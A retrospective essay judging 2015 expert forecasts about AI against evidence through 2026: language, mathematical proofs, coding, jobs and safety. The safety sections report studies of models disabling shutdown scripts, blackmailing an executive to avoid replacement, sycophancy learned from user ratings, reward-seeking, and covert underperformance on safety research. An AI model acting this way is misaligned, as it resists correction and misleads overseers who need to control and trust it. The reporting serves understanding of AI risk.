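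Brooks and Marcus can still be partly defended, because data and computers were not quite enough by themselves. Researchers also needed the transformer and better training methods. This helps Brooks, who had allowed for new ideas, more than it helps Marcus. Marcus had set out three routes to general AI: faster machines, better learning algorithms with more data, or an understanding of what evolution built into the human brain. He bet on the third, but machines gained command of language through the first two, with hardly any help from the third, so his expectation failed.

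Two of the sceptics' observations did survive, one of them about trust. Marcus said in a 2016 talk, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?*, that AI was nowhere near summarising an article "in a way that you trust". Models now routinely summarise articles, but they still make up answers. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that fails to answer a factual question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. In its autumn 2026 tests, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for one version of Google's Gemini 4. A person who could do a day's skilled programming would usually know when they had no idea, so Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance still applies. However, the spread between models suggests that the fault is not built into the method.

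The other is about how much data the machines need. Gopnik (2015) observed in *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?* that a baby learns to recognise a cat from a few examples, while a network needed an enormous number of labelled pictures. The gap remains in language. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported in their findings from the BabyLM Challenge (2023), a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words and that large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more. Engineers got round the difference by finding more text, but they did not explain why the difference exists.

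Brooks turned to a larger doubt in a 2019 talk, *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, asking whether decades of ever-faster computers had led scientists into a dead end in understanding animals as machines. They may have, but that would be a problem for neuroscience, and the language models of the next few years did not depend on solving it.

### Expectation 3: machines will not create anything original

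Press coverage made some respondents sound more definite about this than they were. Rafaeli's column, which Edge carries in English translation, reported that the neurobiologist Leo Chalupa doubted machines would be capable of abstract thought, and seemed to attribute to the novelist Bruce Sterling the view that they would never write the script. Neither man's essay belongs in this test. *No Machine Has Ever Thought About The Eternal Questions* (Chalupa, 2015) is about questions such as "why am I here", which Chalupa thought required consciousness and a sense of self. Sterling called Apple's assistant Siri an "actress machine" working for a Californian corporation and made no forecast about scripts.

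Popova argued that imagination requires living with uncertainty, whereas the algorithms behind machines run on "if this, then that". She didn't rule out imaginative machines, and supposed that their ideals would differ from human ones. But her description of the machines was already out of date. A neural network doesn't follow a list of such rules, and a language model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, which is at least a way of handling uncertainty.

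The anthropologist Scott Atran made the clearest prediction. In *What Neuroscience And Machine Models Of The Mind Should Be Looking For*, Atran (2015) did not think machines would "ever" capture critically creative thought, including new scientific hypotheses "or even ordinary language production", if AI went on looking for statistical patterns in past data. He pointed out that Newton had to imagine a world without friction and Einstein had to imagine chasing a beam of light, neither of which anyone has experienced. Such ideas, he argued, come from discarding information, while a statistical learner absorbs it. Yet he saw no reason in principle why machines should not create new forms of art and architecture or invent medicines.

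AI did go on looking for statistical patterns, so his condition was met. The part about ordinary language was wrong within eight years.

Science took longer. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic version of the better-known P ≠ NP. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some terms where the permanent adds them all. Computers calculate determinants quickly even for large tables. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any fixed power of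 the table's size. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came the same month. Bernhard Riemann had posed that problem, about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, predicted in his Edge essay that people would find it hard to accept answers from an alien intelligence, citing their unease about computer proofs as an early sign. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step, so nobody has to accept the machine's answer on trust.

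Gopnik might not be impressed by these proofs. She wrote in 2015 that proving theorems had turned out to be easy for computers, which overstated what they could prove at the time, and that the hard part is deciding which of infinitely many hypotheses are worth testing. People chose both of these problems, and that does limit what the proofs show. But a mathematician who settles a famous question also has to choose, at every stage, among countless ideas, most of which lead nowhere, and generations of good mathematicians had chosen wrongly. The successful choice can reasonably be called an original idea even though somebody else had asked the question.

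The evidence on art is more mixed. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) compared short passages that creative writing graduates and AI models wrote in the style of fifty award-winning authors. Expert readers, who did not know which were which, strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked from ordinary instructions. The preference reversed once the researchers had trained a model further on the complete works of the author being imitated. Machine prose therefore need not be recognisably worse than human prose, though imitating an admired novelist for 450 words is far from writing a new kind of novel and does not prove literary genius.

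The discoveries alone were enough to refute this expectation. Most of the people who came closest to asserting it worked outside computing, including the anthropologist Atran, the journalist Kreye and the writer Popova.

Gopnik, a psychologist, had asked a narrower question, whether machines could be as smart as three-year-olds, and has kept asking versions of it. In *AIs Versus Four-Year-Olds* (2019), she wrote that the most sophisticated AIs were still far from solving problems that four-year-olds find easy. In a 2025 article in *Science* with Henry Farrell and others, she described large models as a cultural technology, like writing or print, that lets people use what other people have learned. That description fits how the models get their knowledge, but it accounts less well for a proof that no person had found.

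### Expectation 4: AI will write and improve AI software

The boldest predictions came from people in computing. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at MIT and Harvard, listed occupations that AI would replace, including engineers, scientists "and of course AI programmers". In the extract that MIRI published, he wrote that AIs could then become "self-perfecting" and leave human minds behind. He did not expect this to happen instantly, and thought many narrow systems would come first. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, called AI a "metatechnology", a technology that can develop other technologies, with people or perhaps without them.

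The software designer Kai Krause thought the idea of a single machine taking over was laughable and that machine consciousness was much harder than the experts supposed. But he conceded that anything engineers could approach by repeated small improvements "can and will be achieved, sooner than many think". Programming fits this description well, because a computer can run a program, test whether it works and try again. Much AI research does too. This is probably why machines have advanced faster in these two fields than in work where nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded.

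The first half of the expectation has come true. METR found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. By then, AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

It is harder to establish whether this speeds up progress, because people can write more code without getting more done, and they are poor judges of the difference. In an experiment that METR published in July 2025, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they used them. The result is a good reason to distrust anecdotes, but it is weak evidence about models that handle tasks of a day or more, because the tools of early 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour.

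The pace of progress is better evidence. When METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, it estimated that they had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Companies were also spending far more on chips and staff, and nobody has separated the effect of that spending from the effect of AI's own work. But it would be surprising if machines that do skilled research programming had contributed nothing to the speedup. The expectation held up, although Bach's self-perfecting machines, which would need no people, had not arrived.

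## Were they right about danger, control and work?

### Expectation 5: machines will not seek power unless people build in the drive

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) made the clearest case in the collection against fearing a robot takeover. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributed the ambition of human despots to the natural selection of one species of primate. Robots have no such history, so he thought people who feared a takeover were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto them.

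The social psychologist Roy Baumeister (2015), in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, similarly argued that living things care what happens to them because they evolved to survive, whereas a computer doesn't care about anything. The computer scientist Roger Schank (2015), in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, told readers not to worry about robot servants forming a union, because nobody would have a reason to build in that ability.

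Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, agreed with Pinker that goals are separate from intelligence, but drew the opposite conclusion. Most systems, whatever their goal, will do better at it if nobody turns them off and if they have more computing power, money and copies of themselves. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems would prefer to stay on even without a fear of death, because it can't prove anything while it is off. Omohundro's argument was about what a machine would find useful, rather than what it would want for its own sake, which had been Pinker's question. The computer scientist Danny Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, also expected ambitious machines, "hungry for power".

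In 2015 nobody could test this. Ten years later, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish had language models work through simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they reported that several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models they tested complied once told plainly that shutdown took priority over the problems. The two researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions, not a wish to survive. That is reassuring about the models' motives, but it hardly supports Pinker's view, because a machine that blocks its own shutdown to finish its maths problems is almost exactly Omohundro's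 example.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues went further in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They put sixteen leading models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one version, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with a newer system and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. These results roughly matched what Baumeister had joked about, that computers with an urge to survive would turn on the computer industry because newer computers make old ones obsolete.

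The researchers had written a scenario that left the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models had also learned from human writing, which is full of people, and fictional robots, trying to stay alive. Baumeister could argue that the drive still comes from evolution, through that writing. But nobody put it there deliberately, so the expectation that somebody would have to was wrong.

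### Expectation 6: machines will pursue their goals in ways people did not want

People who worried about AI in 2015 mostly did not expect machines to hate anyone. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) accepted that AI is not malevolent by nature. He compared the danger to the one ants face when people who have nothing against them build a hydroelectric dam where their anthill is.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, explained how a well-meant goal could go wrong. In his example, engineers show a learning system pictures of happy, smiling people and label them as good outcomes. At first the system makes people smile, and the engineers conclude that their method works. Later it becomes clever enough to invent molecular machinery, and it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. These fit what the system learned from the labels, but not what the engineers meant. Early success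 is therefore poor evidence that the method works, because the system could not yet satisfy the labels in this easier way.

Several respondents hoped, in effect, that such a system would work out for itself that smiley faces are worthless. In the extracts that MIRI published, Dirk Helbing suggested letting machines evolve their own, superior ethics, and Alexander Wissner-Gross thought that destructive behaviour would be unintelligent because it is hard to reverse. Yudkowsky answered with the philosopher David Hume's observation that statements about what is the case never imply, by themselves, what ought to be. A machine could therefore know precisely what people want and still rank the outcomes in the opposite order.

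Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, was less certain than his reputation suggests. He thought recent work had shown that the control problem was harder than one might suppose, but allowed that it might have an easy solution or need no special effort. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, wanted AI researchers to follow the example of the Manhattan Project scientists, who checked before the first nuclear test whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

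A mild version of the smiley-face story happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. People like being agreed with, so agreement earned good ratings. Russell had hoped in 2015 that machines could learn from people what is desirable. Companies now train them partly in this way, but the machines learn what people reward, which isn't always desirable.

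Newer experiments show how training can produce the problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that the grader would score one thing highly but the users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would score highly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

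These experiments show that a model can learn to seek a high score instead of serving the task's purpose, and can do so without disclosing it. They do not settle whether machines will one day try to take over. A model that seeks high scores may have no plans beyond the next one, and doing poor work on certain tasks does not in itself give a model power. Højmark and colleagues also left out the safety training that a released model would get. A takeover would require lasting goals, the ability to act on them in the world, and success in hiding them from people who are looking for them.

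That is enough to say this expectation held up. Yudkowsky complained in 2015 that AI was too simple to exhibit most of the difficulties he foresaw, so nobody could test a solution. AI is now advanced enough for researchers to run such tests.

It also means that Pinker's side rebutted a claim the other side had not made. Pinker's side was right that intelligence does not bring a desire for conquest, but the warnings from Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Tegmark did not depend on that desire. An indifferent machine with a badly chosen goal could still do a great deal of damage.

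Knowledge of computing did not decide who took which side. MIRI's list of computer specialists includes Russell, Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Tallinn and Hillis, who took the danger seriously, but also Schank, who did not. Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, were worried too. In 2015 Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed eminent AI researchers who took the danger seriously, in reply to journalists who kept quoting the same few sceptics. It added that both camps agreed that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demanding a ban on AI research was idiotic. Yudkowsky has since broken with that consensus, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

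### Expectation 7: engineers will add adequate safeguards and be able to stop a machine

Pinker thought it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along. He argued that makers of table saws and space heaters already do so using common sense. He expected AI to improve slowly enough to leave plenty of time to learn from each small step, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

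Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, had a more specific plan. He described four steps to such an explosion and considered whether it could be stopped at any of the last three. Machines might run out of useful discoveries to make, but few engineers would bet that their field had reached its limits. Governments could regulate the automated design of new algorithms and hardware, but the rules would be hard to enforce. In the last step, a system gives its creations the freedom and resources to build successors. Dietterich wanted people to restrict those resources, and thought this was easy, since engineers do it whenever they test a new device. He dismissed the worry that a devious system might talk people into giving it more resources, calling it good material for science fiction.

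Omohundro warned of dangerous drives in AI but also believed that people could keep control, because even the most powerful AI must obey the laws of mathematics. He cited a calculation that the entire universe, running as a quantum computer since the Big Bang, could not have found a difficult 500-bit cryptographic key. This is true of hard keys, but an AI may be able to get around the encryption without finding the key, and Omohundro himself called existing computer security "woefully inadequate".

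OpenAI's flattering update is a fair test of Pinker's view. The safeguards failed because the company's standard tests did not measure flattery, and it released the update although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and then changed its testing, so people noticed and corrected their mistake much as Pinker said they would.

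Yudkowsky objected that correcting a machine works only while it cannot resist. With something smarter than people, he wrote, "we may have to get it right the first time". Engineers gain practice each time they successfully correct a weaker system, but they cannot refute his objection that way, however often they do it.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Dietterich's last step has not happened, because people still decide which systems get computers to run on. He treated limiting that step as a technical matter, and technically it may well be as easy as he said. But a company doing a quarter of its research this way would have to give up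 the benefit, which is harder. People have also plainly granted some autonomy to systems they do not understand, which Dietterich wrote they must not do.

Russell has kept working on how to make a machine accept being switched off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. If someone then reaches for the switch, the machine has evidence that it was about to do something wrong, and so a reason to allow the shutdown. A machine sure of its goal has no such reason. This is an elegant answer to Omohundro, but nothing guarantees that the large language models of 2026 reason this way.

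Pinker repeated his case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that it was absurd to think people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. In November 2026, he and Tegmark signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Pinker may not have changed his mind about AI takeovers, since the signers also included people who want AI to develop faster. But he evidently no longer thinks AI companies can be relied on to use common sense about safety.

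The expectation partly held up. Engineers have added many safeguards, though these were not always adequate, and people have so far been able to withdraw the systems that misbehaved.

### Expectation 8: people will rely too much on systems that nobody fully understands

In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, the computer scientist Kleinberg and the economist Mullainathan (2015) described a bank that uses an algorithm to approve small loans. The algorithm has learned from millions of past applications and does better than human staff, but nobody knows how it reaches its decisions. As a result, nobody can tell a rejected customer what to change before applying again, an executive whether a system that works in Britain will work in Brazil, or a data scientist what further information to collect. The algorithm also works well only on cases like those it learned from, and nobody can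 say exactly where that range ends.

Researchers have since made progress in working out how models reach their answers, and their findings confirm that the problem was real. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces the steps by which the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to get the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which did not match the method the researchers had traced. Their technique gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

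Kleinberg and Mullainathan thought people might not need to fully understand a machine if they developed a good sense of when to trust it. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, doubted that they would. People have credited programs with too much understanding ever since ELIZA, and he feared "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Doctors, for example, would sensibly defer to a more reliable diagnostic machine, because overruling it would invite a malpractice suit, and in time they would lose the skill to diagnose without it.

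There is some evidence that this happens. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed as well, but the drop is large enough to be worrying.

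Voters are starting to trust chatbots too. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported a survey taken before the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) described a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

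The most serious accusations are in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has decided these claims, so they are weaker evidence than the test of election answers.

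Two computer specialists thought that the people behind the machines were the greater danger. Krause worried about the insurers, drug companies and armies that were already licensing AI. The security engineer Ross Anderson (2015), in *He Who Pays The AI, Calls The Tune*, expected people to see the world increasingly through AI tools, which would let governments and advertisers influence what they saw. Propagandists have since used AI more crudely, to write deceptive text rather than to control what the tools show people. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and an Iranian one that placed nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials,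 while the Iranians' AI-written comments attracted little notice.

Dennett came to share some of this concern. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in *The Atlantic* in 2023, a year before his death, he called for laws against passing off an AI as a human being. He was less right to call machines clueless, given what they can now do in mathematics and programming. But a machine that is usually right is easier to trust too much, and his expectation that people would do so held up.

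### Expectation 9: competition will push AI into use faster than is safe

Omohundro listed the military systems that had appeared in 2014, including autonomous missiles and robot submarines. He predicted that arms races between companies and between armies would lead to faster deployment than anyone would otherwise want. Bach expected that once generally intelligent machines were feasible, every large organisation would have to use them or "be threatened with extinction".

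It is usually difficult to prove that a company hurried because of its rivals, but AI companies have written into their safety policies that rivals' actions can affect their precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic came with a similar complaint, that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not.

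Governments have talked in the same way. The American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Tallinn had taken comfort from the treaties and protocols that followed earlier scares about technologies such as genetic engineering, but no comparable treaty or protocol yet binds the main competitors in AI.

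The expectation held up, because a company that would take more precautions if it had no rivals is moving too fast by its own standard of safety. That is true even though no catastrophe has followed and the pace may have been safe.

### Expectation 10: machines will take over a large share of paid work

Bach's list of occupations that AI would replace included administrators, designers and military strategists as well as programmers. In MIRI's extract, the roboticist Joshua Bongard said the effect on jobs depended on the machine's instructions. A machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt would probably destroy more jobs than it created, but one told to educate a displaced worker would create some.

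Others expected people and machines to work together. The software artist Scott Draves pointed out that when evolution produced complex cells, and later brains, the older systems stayed on and worked with the new ones. Sejnowski predicted that machines would make people smarter, as had already happened in chess. After a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people kept playing, trained with chess programs and improved. Talented children far from the great chess centres could get a strong opponent at home. He still said in 2018 that the future belonged to people and machines together.

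Chess is a misleading example, though. People enjoy playing it and will pay to watch other people play, so a stronger machine does not make the players redundant. A company employs accountants only to get its accounts done, so a machine that did the work better could replace them. The best evidence for partnership in 2015 came from offices. *How People Will Use AI to Do Their Jobs Better* (2015), an article that drew on the Edge essays, reported that AI was helping workers far more often than replacing them.

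By 2026 economists were looking for the effect in employment figures and reaching different conclusions. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were also struggling to get jobs that AI barely affects,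 which suggests that a weak labour market was at least part of the cause.

If AI is the reason for the American and French figures, employers seem to be responding first by hiring fewer beginners, which might not show up in a count of redundancies. That would also be a problem for Sejnowski's partnership, because beginners who are never hired don't get the experience that would make them useful partners later.

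Programming shows why the two camps are hard to separate. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so by Bach's measure it has taken over the work. Engineers still direct and review it, as Sejnowski would have expected. Whether they stay depends on how long their judgment adds something the machines lack, and nobody in 2015 predicted how long that would be. Machines have taken over many tasks but not yet a large share of paid work, so the question is still open.
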